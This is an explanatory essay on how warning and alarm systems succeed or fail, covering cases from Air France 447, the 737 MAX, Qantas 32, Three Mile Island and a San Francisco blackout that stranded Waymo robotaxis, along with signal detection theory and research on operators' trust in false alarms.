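The long silence after 2:11:45 was of the second kind. The computers had marked the angle-of-attack data as invalid, but the pilots heard only the warning stop. The brief silence at 2:10:13 was closer to the third kind, because the computers were still comparing the angle of attack with a threshold, but that threshold was based on false Mach numbers. The missing disagree alert on the 737 MAX and the frozen vanes of the XL Airways A320 are also examples of the third kind.

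An interface can easily separate the first two cases, because the system already has the information. The A330 does this for other functions. If the speed data are invalid, a flag appears on the speed scale, and if the flight director is unavailable to both pilots, a red flag replaces the bars. A message that the stall warning was unavailable would work the same way. The two copilots had missed a loud voice warning and might have missed the message too, but it could have helped the captain, who had no other way to know that the end of the warning did not mean that the situation had improved. A failure that the system has not detected is harder to announce, because exposing it requires an independent check, such as the tests that Boeing now applies to each vane.

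### Should a stall warning ever switch itself off?

There are good reasons for a validity rule. When an aircraft taxis slowly, almost no air flows past its vanes, and they can point in any direction. A stall warning on the ground would distract the crew, and pilots who hear alarms based on bad data learn to distrust good ones. This distrust can develop easily, as the dismissal of brief stall warnings before 2009 shows.

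The A330's rule is weak because it uses measured airspeed as a stand-in for airflow. An airliner of this size cannot stay in level flight at 60 knots, so a lower reading in flight means that either the probes are wrong or the aircraft is in serious trouble. Neither is evidence that the wing is flying normally. A designer could apply the rule only on the ground. The A330 already distinguishes between ground and flight for other purposes, such as setting the power of the probe heaters.

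A warning that never switches off is also dangerous. On one Lion Air 737 MAX flight, the stick shaker, one of the most urgent signals in the cockpit, gave a false stall warning all the way to Jakarta while the crew had to fly, talk and diagnose the fault.

Bad air data can produce opposite warnings at the same time. In 1996 the crew of an Aeroperu Boeing 757 got an overspeed warning while the stick shaker was active, because maintenance workers had left tape over the static ports. The aircraft hit the sea after about 30 minutes of flight.

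A compromise would be to require better evidence for stopping a warning than for leaving it on. Only valid data could start the warning, and only valid data showing a safe angle of attack could end it. On flight 447 such a warning would have continued to the end, including while the pilot was raising the nose. A false warning could also continue indefinitely, so pilots would need a way to silence it. European certification rules may already be close to this approach. In an exchange between Owain Glyndwr and DozyWannabe (2012), pseudonymous members of the pilots' forum PPRuNe, one quotes a rule that a stall warning, once started, must continue until the angle of attack has returned to about where the warning began. He says the wording comes from an amendment made after the accident, and takes it to rule out a cut-off based on speed. A forum post is weak evidence for what a regulation requires,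 and a rule for new designs would not by itself change aircraft already in service.

The BEA recommended that EASA require a review of how the stall warning works when measured speeds are very low, and determine when a dedicated visual signal should accompany the sound. It also asked EASA to study a specific alert for cases in which the computers detect a fault like the blocked probes, so that crews would learn the cause. It wanted one review to consider whether a pilot should have to press a button before the flight director bars return, and another to make the bars either disappear or give correct guidance during a stall warning. In 2011 it had already asked EASA and the FAA to evaluate whether airliners should have to display the angle of attack.

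The changes that Air France and Airbus had made by July 2012 were mostly to pitot probes and training. Air France had replaced the type of probe involved across its A330 and A340 fleet by 11 June 2009, and EASA later banned that type from both models. Air France also added simulator sessions on flying at high altitude in alternate law and on the approach to a stall, with the stall warning sounding. Airbus recommended similar training to its customers. Better probes make the failure rarer, and training may improve the crew's response, but neither gives the crew a clearer signal when the failure occurs.

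### A normal display that contradicted a true alert

An alert can also lose credibility because another display looks normal. On the night of 4 February 2021, a Qantas A330 was cruising at about 40,000 feet between Sydney and Perth when an alert appeared for excessive cabin altitude. Cabin altitude, the height at which the outside air would have the same pressure as the cabin air, had risen above 9,550 feet. The crew were required to put on oxygen masks at once and descend quickly to 10,000 feet, because a lack of oxygen impairs judgement. They checked the pressurisation display to confirm the problem, but it showed the system working normally.

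The alert was right. Australia's transport safety bureau, the ATSB, traced the contradiction to the aircraft's two cabin pressure controllers, one of which runs the system while the other stands by. The active controller had a faulty pressure sensor and could not detect the fault, so it let the cabin slowly lose pressure. The standby controller measured the loss and triggered the alert, but the display still took its figures from the active controller. The pilots were therefore comparing the alert with figures from the faulty sensor, and nothing on the display showed that the two controllers' readings differed.

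They searched the manual for guidance and put on their masks about seven minutes after the alert. They then began a precautionary descent and a diversion to Adelaide. Soon afterwards the displayed cabin altitude jumped, and they changed to an emergency descent. The aircraft landed safely. The passengers had not been in immediate danger; a separate sensor releases their masks at a cabin altitude of about 14,000 feet.

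Airbus had known of this design limitation and required crews to act on the alert even if no other indication confirmed it. But it had put that instruction in the procedure's introduction rather than among the steps that pilots read and carry out, so crews had to remember it. Pilots are normally expected to check an alert against a second source, which made the exception harder to recall. Airbus had published a modification that would have prevented the loss of pressure control, but few airlines had installed it, and this aircraft did not have it. The ATSB urged operators to install the modification and issued a formal recommendation to Airbus, which was reviewing its safeguards but had not yet said what it would change or when.

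## Many alarms at once

The crew of Air France 447 received a long list of lost functions that did not include the cause. Such lists are common because aircraft systems share sensors, electrical power and hydraulic pressure. When a shared part fails, each system that depends on it issues an alert about its own loss. An alarm flood occurs when alerts arrive faster than the operator can read and act on them.

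### One false angle on the 737 MAX

On the two 737 MAX flights that crashed, and on the Lion Air flight the night before the first crash, one false vane reading spread through the aircraft like this:

- The left vane supplies a false, high angle of attack.
  - The stall warning system uses the angle, and the captain's stick shaker starts.
  - The left air data unit uses it to correct airspeed and altitude, and both come out too low.
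    - The left and right airspeeds differ, and IAS DISAGREE appears (IAS is indicated airspeed).
    - The left and right altitudes differ, and ALT DISAGREE appears.
  - The system that makes the control column heavier near a stall applies uneven hydraulic pressure, and the FEEL DIFF PRESS light comes on.
  - MCAS trims the aircraft nose-down, and the pilot has to pull harder to hold the nose up.

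The NTSB found the stick shaker, both disagree messages and the nose-down trim on all three flights. The light appears only in what the captain of the earlier Lion Air flight told an engineer after landing. The Ethiopian crew also got the master caution for the vane's heater.

None of the alerts in this tree identified the vane, and they led to different procedures. The normal response to a stick shaker is to lower the nose, which MCAS was already doing. The crew of the earlier Lion Air flight went through three checklists, for unreliable airspeed, altitude disagreement and a runaway stabiliser. Only the third stopped MCAS. The captain cut power to the stabiliser motor, restored it, saw the problem return almost at once and cut the power again. On the next day's flight, the crew countered MCAS with the trim switches but left the motor's power on. The first officer asked air traffic control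 for the aircraft's altitude and later its speed, apparently to find out which display was right.

### The alerts missing from Boeing's simulator tests

In Boeing's simulator tests of an unintended MCAS activation, engineers moved the stabiliser as fast and for as long as MCAS would. The test pilots saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and felt the control column become heavier. They did not get the stick shaker or the IAS DISAGREE and ALT DISAGREE alerts, because Boeing simulated the movement without the false vane reading that could cause it. Boeing told the NTSB that it was testing how pilots responded to the movement, whatever its cause.

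That approach works only if pilots respond in the same way with and without the other alerts. Boeing assumed, as FAA guidance allowed, that pilots would easily recognise the movement, act at once to relieve the force on the column and follow the memorised procedure. It therefore classed an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two grades below "catastrophic". The grade determines how unlikely a failure has to be and how much protection the design needs.

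The crews on the three flights each responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts could affect pilots' responses. Three flights cannot show how much of the difficulty came from the alerts and how much from training or the pilots' earlier experience. Repeating the simulator test with and without the other alerts would have measured the alerts' effect directly.

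### What the safety board asked for

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA in September 2019. Some concern the assumptions about pilots. Where a manufacturer relies on an immediate, correct response, for example, its safety assessment should consider every alert that could accompany the failure. Two others concern the cockpit itself:

- **A-19-15** asks the FAA to develop design standards for diagnostic tools that make failure indications clearer and rank them better.
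- **A-19-16** asks the FAA to require such tools on airliners once the standards exist.

According to a statement to the Senate Commerce Committee, Indonesia's investigators repeated all seven in their final report on the Lion Air crash.

In 1996 an FAA team had already written that secondary alerts could make it hard for crews on some aircraft to identify the primary failure. After Air France 447, the BEA made a recommendation on a dedicated alert. The NTSB notes that the recommendation was closed in February 2019, with EASA's response rated "partially adequate".

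Congress has since enacted part of what the NTSB wanted. A section of the U.S. Code, *Pilot training requirements*, requires manufacturers to base their assumptions about pilots' response times on test data or other technical evidence, once the FAA has issued the necessary regulations. The next section bars the FAA from certifying a new airliner unless its alerting system distinguishes warnings, cautions and advisories and helps the crew decide which action comes first. This corresponds roughly to A-19-16 but is narrower, because it exempts designs whose manufacturers applied for certification before 27 December 2020 and does not require such systems on aircraft already in service. It also does not specify how the system should rank actions, which the standards in A-19-15 would specify.

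For the 737 MAX, Congress instead required the changes described earlier, including the system that tests each vane. If that system blocks a false angle before other computers use it, most of the alarms it would trigger never occur. A more general diagnostic tool could be harder to add. Claims Journal (2019) reported that newer airliners such as the Boeing 787 and Airbus A350 have computerised alerting and automated checklists, but that the 737's older technology might make these features difficult to install.

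### Qantas 32: true alerts and time to read them

Computerised checklists put tasks in order, but the crew still has to carry them out. On 4 November 2010, four minutes after Qantas flight 32 left Singapore for Sydney, a turbine disc burst in one of the Airbus A380's four engines. According to the ATSB's *In-flight uncontained engine failure overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013), the fragments damaged about 650 wires. Most were in two bundles, one in the left wing and one in the belly, and the belly bundle carried backups for some of the systems that depended on the wing bundle.

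The A380's pilots later recalled 17 kinds of message, covering systems including hydraulics, electrical power, flight controls, brakes and fuel. World of Aviation cites reports of more than 50 warnings. Airbus found that every message matched a real condition of the aircraft, unlike on the 737 MAX, where one false value produced several misleading alerts.

The A380's ECAM displays the procedure for the most urgent fault first. The pilot who is not flying reads each step aloud, carries it out and marks it as done. The crew finish one procedure before starting the next, unless a more urgent fault appears and its procedure interrupts the current one. Less urgent messages are further down the list, often off the screen.

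The first message was about an overheated turbine. The crew had to reduce the affected engine to idle and watch it for 30 seconds. During the wait, a fire warning appeared for a second or two, and the 30 seconds began again. The crew shut the engine down and tried to discharge both its fire extinguishers, but got no confirmation that either had worked.

About eight minutes after the burst, the crew began to doubt the messages. The damage was on the left, but one message concerned the "yellow" hydraulic system, which gets its power from the two engines on the right. The pilots called up the engine and hydraulic displays, discussed what they saw, and decided that an ECAM fault was unlikely. But they did not follow every procedure automatically. When messages about the fuel system appeared, they chose not to transfer any more fuel because they did not know which tanks and pipes were intact.

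The crew repeated some of the work. Resetting the fuel computer brought back procedures they had already completed, and a low-oil advisory for the destroyed engine kept returning. The initial procedures took about 50 minutes.

The crew could spend that long because the aircraft was controllable, the autopilot still worked and there was enough fuel. They held near the airport and landed about an hour and three-quarters after the burst. The Ethiopian 737 crew had fewer messages to deal with but only about six minutes.

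Qantas 32 also had five pilots in the cockpit instead of the usual two or three, because a check captain was assessing the captain and a second check captain was supervising the first. The extra pilots made the alarms easier to handle, although having time mattered more. They made announcements to passengers, inspected the wing from the cabin and helped to calculate the landing distance. The first calculation gave no result, but when they entered the aircraft's actual weight, it gave a margin of 100 metres. The aircraft stopped about 150 metres before the end of the runway. The ATSB thought that a smaller crew might have stayed in the air longer or dropped less important tasks, but that this was unlikely to have affected safety.

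Even this crew missed a signal. Michael von Reth, who was in charge of the cabin, saw the wing break open and tried to call the cockpit on the emergency channel. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the call set off a horn, which the pilots cancelled along with the other alarms without recognising it. They learned about the damage when von Reth's next call got through and a pilot went to look.

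After landing, the crew tried to switch off the remaining engines, but the damage had cut the controls to one of them. Its cockpit switch showed the crew's command to shut down, although the engine had not stopped. The first officer told the fire commander that the crew had already shut it down, and the commander answered that it was still running. It ran for about three hours until firefighters drowned it with foam.

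### A valve light at Three Mile Island

A similar difference between a command and its result helped cause the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, a relief valve opened to lower the pressure in the reactor's cooling system. It should have closed seconds later but stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it.

A light in the control room was on while the valve's control circuit had power to hold the valve open. When the system cut that power, the light went out, and the operators concluded that the valve had closed. No sensor measured its position. The operators had other evidence, including a high temperature in the pipe beyond the valve, but they attributed the temperature to a known leak. A gauge suggested that the system held too much water, so they reduced the emergency cooling. More than two hours passed before anyone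 closed a second valve to stop the loss of water. By then, the reactor core was badly damaged, and about half of it eventually melted.

The presidential commission on the accident, led by the mathematician John Kemeny, found that more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes. The control room had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that recorded alarms fell more than two hours behind.

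A better ranking of alarms could have helped the operators notice the escaping water, but it could not have corrected the valve light. Any system that works out the cause of a flood of alarms depends on the accuracy of its inputs. If such a system had treated the light as proof that the valve was closed, it would have ruled out the correct explanation.

### How many alarms are too many

In the process industries, such as oil refining and chemicals, two publications set numerical limits on alarms for each operator. EEMUA 191 is a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association in Britain, first published in 1999. ISA-18.2 is a standard from the International Society of Automation in the United States, first published in 2009.

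| Situation | Guide or standard | Rate for one operator | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal running, long-term average | Both | About 1 in 10 minutes | Very likely to be acceptable |
| Normal running, long-term average | ISA-18.2 | About 2 in 10 minutes | The most that is manageable |
| Normal running, long-term average | EEMUA 191 | More than 1 a minute | Very likely to be unacceptable |
| First 10 minutes after a major upset | EEMUA 191 | Fewer than 10 | Should be manageable |
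| First 10 minutes after a major upset | EEMUA 191 | 20 to 100 | Hard to cope with |
| First 10 minutes after a major upset | EEMUA 191 | More than 100 | Operators are likely to stop using the alarms |
| Any 10 minutes | ISA-18.2 | More than 10 | An alarm flood |

ISA-18.2 recommends that a plant spend less than 1 per cent of its time in a flood, and that only about 5 per cent of alarms have the highest priority. These figures are rules of thumb, and ten simple alarms may be easier to handle than three difficult ones. Still, at ten alarms in ten minutes, an operator has one minute to notice each alarm, understand it, decide what to do and act.

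An explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994 shows how far a real event can exceed these limits. Lightning started a fire and disturbed several parts of the plant. Operators kept most of the plant running, and for hours liquid flowed into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut. The control system showed the valve as open, so the display was wrong, as it had been at Three Mile Island. About five hours after the lightning, about 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons escaped from a broken pipe and exploded. Twenty-six people had minor injuries, and repairs cost about £48 million.

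Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that two operators had faced 275 alarms in the last 10.7 minutes. That is one every 2.3 seconds, or about 13 times the ISA-18.2 threshold for each operator. Too many of the alarms were high priority, so the ranking helped little. The operators also lacked a display summarising the whole process, which might have shown them that more liquid was entering the vessel than leaving it.

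The US regulation on cockpit alerts sets no comparable limit.

### Grouping, suppressing and ranking

Designers have three main ways to reduce a flood. Each can also hide a second fault that has nothing to do with the first.

**Grouping by cause** begins with a map of which systems depend on which parts. When several alerts appear close together in time, software searches for a single failure that would explain them all and displays it above its consequences. On the 737 MAX, the display would have shown the left vane failure at the top, with the airspeed and altitude disagreements below it.

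Suppose, however, that ice has also blocked the left pitot probe. This also causes an airspeed disagreement, which the software would group under the vane fault. A crew who stopped using the vane would think they had dealt with the whole problem. The software can reduce this risk by calculating how large an airspeed error the bad vane should cause and giving a separate alert if the actual difference is larger. It should also separate an alert from the group if the alert continues after the supposed cause has gone.

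Designers can go further by **suppressing consequential alerts**, using a rule that stops the system from announcing a fault's expected effects while that fault is active. On Qantas 32, a sensible rule would have removed the repeated low-oil advisory for an engine that the crew had already shut down.

The same flight shows how easily such a rule can suppress too much. One of the A380's hydraulic systems had both low pressure and low fluid. The engine failure could explain the low pressure, because losing an engine also means losing its hydraulic pumps, but it could not explain the low fluid, which suggests a leak. A rule that silenced every message about that system would have hidden the low-fluid message, which was the more important of the two. Similarly, the crew had doubts about the "yellow" system, but a program that dismissed alerts from the undamaged side of the aircraft would have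 suppressed true messages.

In some cases, the original alert has lost its value whether or not the system suppresses it. Let C be the known fault, F a second, independent fault, and B an alert that either can produce. If C always produces B, then

P(B | C and F) = P(B | C and not F) = 1

and therefore

P(F | B and C) = P(F)

Once the operator knows about C, alert B gives no information about F. Suppressing B loses no evidence, but the operator must know that the system can no longer use B to detect F. Otherwise the absence of B can be as misleading as the silent stall warning on Air France 447. To detect F, the system needs a measurement that C does not affect, such as the fluid level in the hydraulic example.

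**Ranking by urgency** keeps every alert but displays the most urgent first. It fails when the alert that would explain the others has a low rank. FlightGlobal reports an example from the ATSB's interim findings on a Virgin Australia Regional Airlines A320 that left Perth on 12 September 2015. As the aircraft climbed through 8,000 feet, its autothrust and autopilot disconnected and the ECAM displayed engine faults. The system also generated the message NAV ADR DISAGREE at that moment, meaning that the sources of air data disagreed. The engine messages filled the small screen and probably pushed the air data message off the bottom.

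The crew dealt with the engine faults first. By the time they saw the air data message, all three airspeed displays showed 250 knots, so they concluded that the angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. They spent about 20 minutes on further procedures. During the descent, the captain's airspeed began to differ from the other two, and a stall warning sounded for six seconds in a turn. The aircraft landed safely. Inspectors found water in all three pitot systems and nothing wrong with the angle-of-attack sensors. Because the crew saw the message late, they missed the period when they could have located the fault by comparing the airspeeds.

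A single list of alarms cannot be sorted by both urgency and cause. In the first minute, a pilot mainly needs to know what to do next, such as set the nose angle and engine power when the airspeed is unreliable. The cause matters more when the crew choose a longer procedure, decide whether to trust a display, or report the fault to mechanics. A display could show the most urgent action in one place and the likely cause in another.

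All three methods are safer if the crew can still find what the system has moved out of sight, though this helps only if they have time to look. On the A380, a status page lists the systems that no longer work, and the word MORE appears if the list continues beyond the screen.

### One blackout, many requests for help

An alarm flood can also come from many machines all working as designed. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation of the utility PG&E cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco. Waymo was operating a large fleet of driverless taxis in the city. Its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a junction where all drivers must stop and take turns, but a car sometimes sends a request for Waymo's remote staff to confirm its choice.

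Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, and that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. Some cars waited for answers in streets that were already congested. Waymo eventually paused the service and directed the cars to pull over and park, then returned them to their depots in stages.

City supervisors examined the effects at a hearing on 2 March 2026. According to the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, more than 1,500 Waymo cars had stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve a car by hand, and first responders moved at least two of them. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. Waymo cars also blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. The surge also slowed Waymo's hotline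 for first responders, and the city complained that one response had taken almost an hour.

For a single car, asking a person for confirmation is a sensible precaution. It takes a few seconds, and the person may notice something the car has missed. But the delay stays short only while few other cars are asking at the same time.

A staff that easily handles unrelated requests can quickly fall behind when one event makes many cars ask for help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet has 1,000 cars, that each asks for help once every five hours, and that an employee needs a minute to answer. The fleet makes 200 requests an hour, which keeps three or four people busy, so a staff of ten has plenty in reserve while the requests come at unrelated times. If a blackout makes each car meet a dark signal every five minutes, and each car asks for help at one in ten of these signals, the fleet makes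 1,200 requests an hour, but ten people can answer only 600. After an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the last one will wait another hour for its answer.

The chance that a car asks at any one signal could be low and still produce this result. What matters is how strongly the requests are correlated. If N cars each have a probability p of needing help at a given moment, and ρ is the correlation between any two of them, the variance of the number needing help is

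Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

If ρ is zero, only the first part remains. For the fleet in the example on a normal day, this gives a standard deviation of about 2 cars. A correlation of 0.1 raises it to about 18, while the average stays between 3 and 4. Testing one car at a time measures p but not ρ, so an engineer could choose a threshold that works well in every individual test and still leave the fleet with far too few people to answer in a blackout.

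Waymo's explanation fits this account. The company said it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment, that they had worked in smaller outages, and that it was now adapting them to the current size of its fleet. But it reported only how many signals the cars crossed, not how many requests they made, so outsiders cannot calculate how often the cars sent them.

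The order in which staff answer requests also matters. Before Waymo had described the backlog, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor methods for sorting and assigning requests could make delays much worse than a staff shortage alone would. He labelled this as speculation, along with his suggestions that the cars might have lost their wireless connection or rejected the advice they received. He also noticed in pictures of the jams that some Waymo cars were blocking others. Answering a request from a car in the middle of a queue does not help if the car in front cannot move. Staff need to release the front car first, but a system that treats each car separately would put it first only by chance.

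Waymo's changes resemble the remedies for alarm floods. It is giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions with fewer confirmations. This is a form of suppression, because the known outage explains the dark signal, and it carries the same risk. A dark junction may also have a police officer directing traffic, as some did that day, or a fire hose across the road, and the car needs to treat these as separate reasons to request help.

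Waymo also told the hearing that it had trained its hotline staff further and introduced a form of triage to rank problems by priority. The stalled cars that did the most harm were in the way of an ambulance and fire crews, so a useful ranking has to include the effect on other people as well as the difficulty the car reports. Waymo declined to say how many remote operators it has per car, how long the stalled cars blocked traffic or when it would add capacity. Without the number of operators per car, the city cannot estimate how large a spike the remote staff could handle in the next blackout.

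## Choosing when to alert: false alarms, misses and trust

Designers of any alert have to balance false alarms, where the alert sounds but there is no hazard, against misses, where it fails to warn of a real one. With a given detector, making either rarer makes the other more common. For example, if a Waymo car asks for help less often, its remote staff have less to do, but the car will sometimes go ahead when it should have asked.

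### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory, which dates from the 1940s, separates how good a detector is from how readily it alerts. Suppose a detector reduces its measurements to one number, such as the difference between two vane readings or the score from a learned model. The number tends to be higher when the hazard is present, but noise makes the values with and without the hazard overlap. The detector alerts when the number exceeds a threshold. The hit rate is the share of hazards that trigger an alert, and the false alarm rate is the share of hazard-free checks that do.

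If the numbers follow normal curves of equal width with and without the hazard, the detector's sensitivity is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. The result is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. A detector with a d′ of zero is no better than chance. Lowering the threshold raises both rates and leaves d′ unchanged, so reducing both kinds of error at once takes a better sensor or a better model.

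### Why most alerts for a rare hazard are false

Operators see the alerts, not the system's false-alarm and miss rates, so the measure that matters to them is the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are true. It depends on both rates and on how common the hazard is.

Take a hazard that is present in 1 of every 10,000 checks, and a detector that catches it 99 per cent of the time with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. A million checks include 100 hazards, of which 99 trigger the alert. So do 1 per cent of the 999,900 safe checks, or 9,999 of them. The positive predictive value is

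99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1%

The detector is right in 99 per cent of checks, but an operator who responds to every alert finds nothing wrong 99 times out of 100. For half of the alerts to be true, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01 per cent. Keeping the same hit rate would then require a detector with a d′ of about 6 instead of 4.65. With the existing detector, an engineer would have to raise the threshold until the hit rate fell to about 81 per cent.

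Air traffic control systems produce many false or unneeded alerts. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* that 62 per cent of alerts about converging aircraft and 91 per cent of low-altitude warnings were nuisances in US centres handling cruising traffic. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts from an 11-month period in West African upper airspace to be false.

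### When a false alarm is worth its cost

A low positive predictive value does not by itself make an alert useless, because a miss can cost far more than a false alarm. Let p be the probability that the hazard is present, given everything the system has measured. Staying silent has an expected cost of p × C(miss), and alerting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C(false alarm). Alerting is cheaper when

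p > C(false alarm) / [C(false alarm) + C(miss)]

If a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, the system should alert whenever the probability exceeds 1 per cent.

The rule applies to each reading separately, so it does not justify the detector in the example just because about 1 per cent of its alerts are true. That figure is an average over strong and weak readings. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) gives the equivalent rule for setting the threshold. With these costs and this base rate, the detector should alert only when a reading is at least 101 times as likely with the hazard as without it. The table compares the resulting threshold with the alternatives, counting each false alarm as one unit of cost and each miss as 99.

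| Threshold | Hazards caught | False alarm rate | Alerts that are true | Cost per million checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never alert | 0% | 0% | – | 9,900 |
| Original setting | 99% | 1% | 1% | about 10,100 |
| Setting from the cost rule | 91% | 0.045% | 17% | about 1,350 |
| Half of alerts true | 81% | 0.008% | 50% | about 1,950 |

The original setting is slightly worse than having no alarm. The best setting still produces about five false alarms for each true alert. Requiring a one-to-one ratio would increase the total cost by allowing more misses.

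The rule works only if the system's probabilities are accurate. Suppose a learned system reports a probability of 0.1 per cent for a group of cases in which the hazard is present 5 per cent of the time. With a threshold of 1 per cent, it never alerts in these cases. Over 1,000 of them, it misses 50 hazards, a loss of 4,950 units, while alerting every time would have produced 950 false alarms, a loss of 950 units. No component has failed and the threshold is correct, so engineers reviewing the alerting logic would find nothing wrong. The error is in the system's calibration, which they have to measure separately.

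The rule also uses a fixed value for the harm a false alarm does, but each false alarm may make people less willing to act on the next alarm.

### What people do when alarms are often false

Operators can depend on an alarm by acting when it sounds, which is called compliance, and by carrying on without checking when it is silent, which is called reliance. An experiment in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) suggested that these are separate forms of trust, and Meyer (2004) developed the distinction in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*. In theory, false alarms should reduce compliance and misses should reduce reliance.

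Later experiments only partly support this separation. Schuler's dissertation, *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (2024), describes a flight simulation by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley in which two groups had aids that were right 60 per cent of the time. One aid made only misses and the other only false alarms. Misses affected only reliance, as predicted, but false alarms affected both reliance and compliance. People with the false-alarm-prone aid also did worse at a simultaneous tracking task than people with no aid.

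False alarms are not always worse than misses, however. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) found that student pilots did better with an alert that produced four false alarms for every miss than with one that produced equal numbers of each. Dixon and colleagues had tested a much more extreme alarm, which sounded on 80 per cent of the occasions when nothing was wrong.

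When false alarms are common, people may respond slowly to alarms or ignore them, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, studied it in four experiments with 256 participants. Participants ran a simulated chemical plant while doing other tasks. The researchers kept the alarm's sensitivity the same but varied how often faults occurred, so that the share of true alarms ranged from 10 to 90 per cent.

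In the first experiment, participants could not check whether an alarm was true. When half or fewer of the alarms were true, most people ignored a substantial number of them. Some of this could be rational, because if alarms are usually false and ignoring one does little harm, the best policy may be to ignore them all. But people often respond to about the same share of alarms as they believe to be true, a strategy called probability matching. If 80 per cent of alarms are true, someone who responds to all of them is right 80 per cent of the time, whereas someone who responds to a random 80 per cent is right 68 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

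In the second experiment, participants could check an alarm against the underlying data, though this took time from their other work. Being able to check greatly reduced the cry-wolf effect. The improvement persisted when checking took more effort, but participants ignored more alarms again when they had an additional task. So a way to check an alarm helps most when the operator has time to use it. The crews who dismissed brief stall warnings on the A330 had no angle-of-attack display to check them against.

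Being able to check alerts may also explain why real controllers can cope with many false ones. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts, of which 47 per cent were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts did not ignore true alerts or respond late to them more often, and aircraft there did not come too close more often. Controllers often acted before the alert sounded because they were already watching the same aircraft on radar. This is good evidence against a universal cry-wolf effect, but it concerns trained specialists who could see the hazard for themselves. A pilot or nurse who depends on the alarm to notice the hazard is less able to cope with false alarms.

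The effect does not necessarily depend on a feeling of distrust. In *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, Wiczorek and Manzey found that people's responses followed how reliable they believed the alarm to be, and that their reported trust did not explain this link. This suggests telling operators how often an alarm is right, although in Schuler's experiments, people given this information adjusted their behaviour only slightly faster than people who had to learn from experience.

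### The 70 per cent estimate

Below some level of accuracy, an alarm could do more harm than good. In 2007 Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon tried to find that level by combining 35 comparisons of people working with and without an imperfect aid. They scored each comparison by whether the aid had made performance significantly better or worse, then fitted a line relating the scores to the aid's reliability. The line crossed from harm to benefit at 70 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 63 to 77. Researchers still cite the figure. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), for example, gives a critical range of 70 to 75 per cent.

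The estimate is less certain than its frequent use suggests. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012) revisited it for the FAA, which was considering whether to show predicted conflicts on air traffic controllers' main radar display. The paper used 34 comparisons from 12 studies and measured the size of each effect, not just its statistical significance. It put the crossing point at 65 per cent, with a confidence interval from 39 to 72. Only two of the studies, both from the same research group, had found that an aid made performance worse, and without them the data would have contained no crossing point to estimate.

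Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2012), in *Operators' Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems*, directly tested alarm reliability around 70 per cent. They gave 65 engineering students a flight simulation with three tasks, including watching four engine gauges. Four groups had a gauge alarm that caught between 69 and 94 per cent of faults, depending on the group, and a fifth had no alarm. Counting operator and alarm together, all four alarm groups detected more faults than the group without one. But eye tracking showed that people with the least reliable alarm gave the gauges as much attention as people with none, so at that reliability the alarm no longer freed them for other work.

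A more basic problem is that "reliability" in the 2007 estimate means the share of all cases, alarms and silences together, in which the aid is right. For rare hazards this figure is of little use. The detector in the earlier example is 99 per cent reliable although nearly all its alerts are false, and an alarm that never sounds would be 99.99 per cent reliable. Rein and colleagues ran into this problem with the FAA's conflict predictor. It passed their 65 per cent mark if they counted many of its correct silences about pairs of aircraft that were never close, and failed if they left all such pairs out. They found no dependable relationship between performance and positive predictive value, so their analysis does not provide a substitute figure.

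There are also theoretical reasons to doubt that any single threshold exists. Meyer and Kuchar calculated the best sensitivity that a person and a binary alarm can reach together, assuming that the two make independent errors. It is approximately

d′(together) ≈ √[d′(person)² + d′(alarm)² − 0.3 × d′(person) × d′(alarm)]

If a person's sensitivity (d′) is 1, adding an equally sensitive alarm raises the combined d′ to about 1.3. An alarm half as sensitive raises it only to 1.08, and a person who trusts that alarm too much can do worse than they would alone. With an alarm twice as sensitive, the combined d′ is 2.06, so the person adds almost nothing and can make the result worse by trusting the alarm too little. Whether an alarm helps therefore depends on how well its user can already tell hazards from safe cases. An alarm with a d′ of 1 is right about 69 per cent of the time when hazards and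 safe cases are equally common. It could help a novice but worsen the performance of an expert who gives it too much weight.

An uninformative aid can also waste time. Zhang and colleagues asked students to sort shapes into two categories with an aid that was right only half the time. The students took longer to answer with it than without it.

### Do graded alarms work better?

A binary alarm sounds the same whether a reading barely passes the threshold or the hazard is almost certain. A likelihood alarm has three or more levels, for example "normal", "possible fault" and "probable fault", so an operator can respond at once to the highest level but check the middle level before acting. Cockpit warnings, cautions and advisories, by contrast, indicate how urgently the crew must act, not how likely the alert is to be true.

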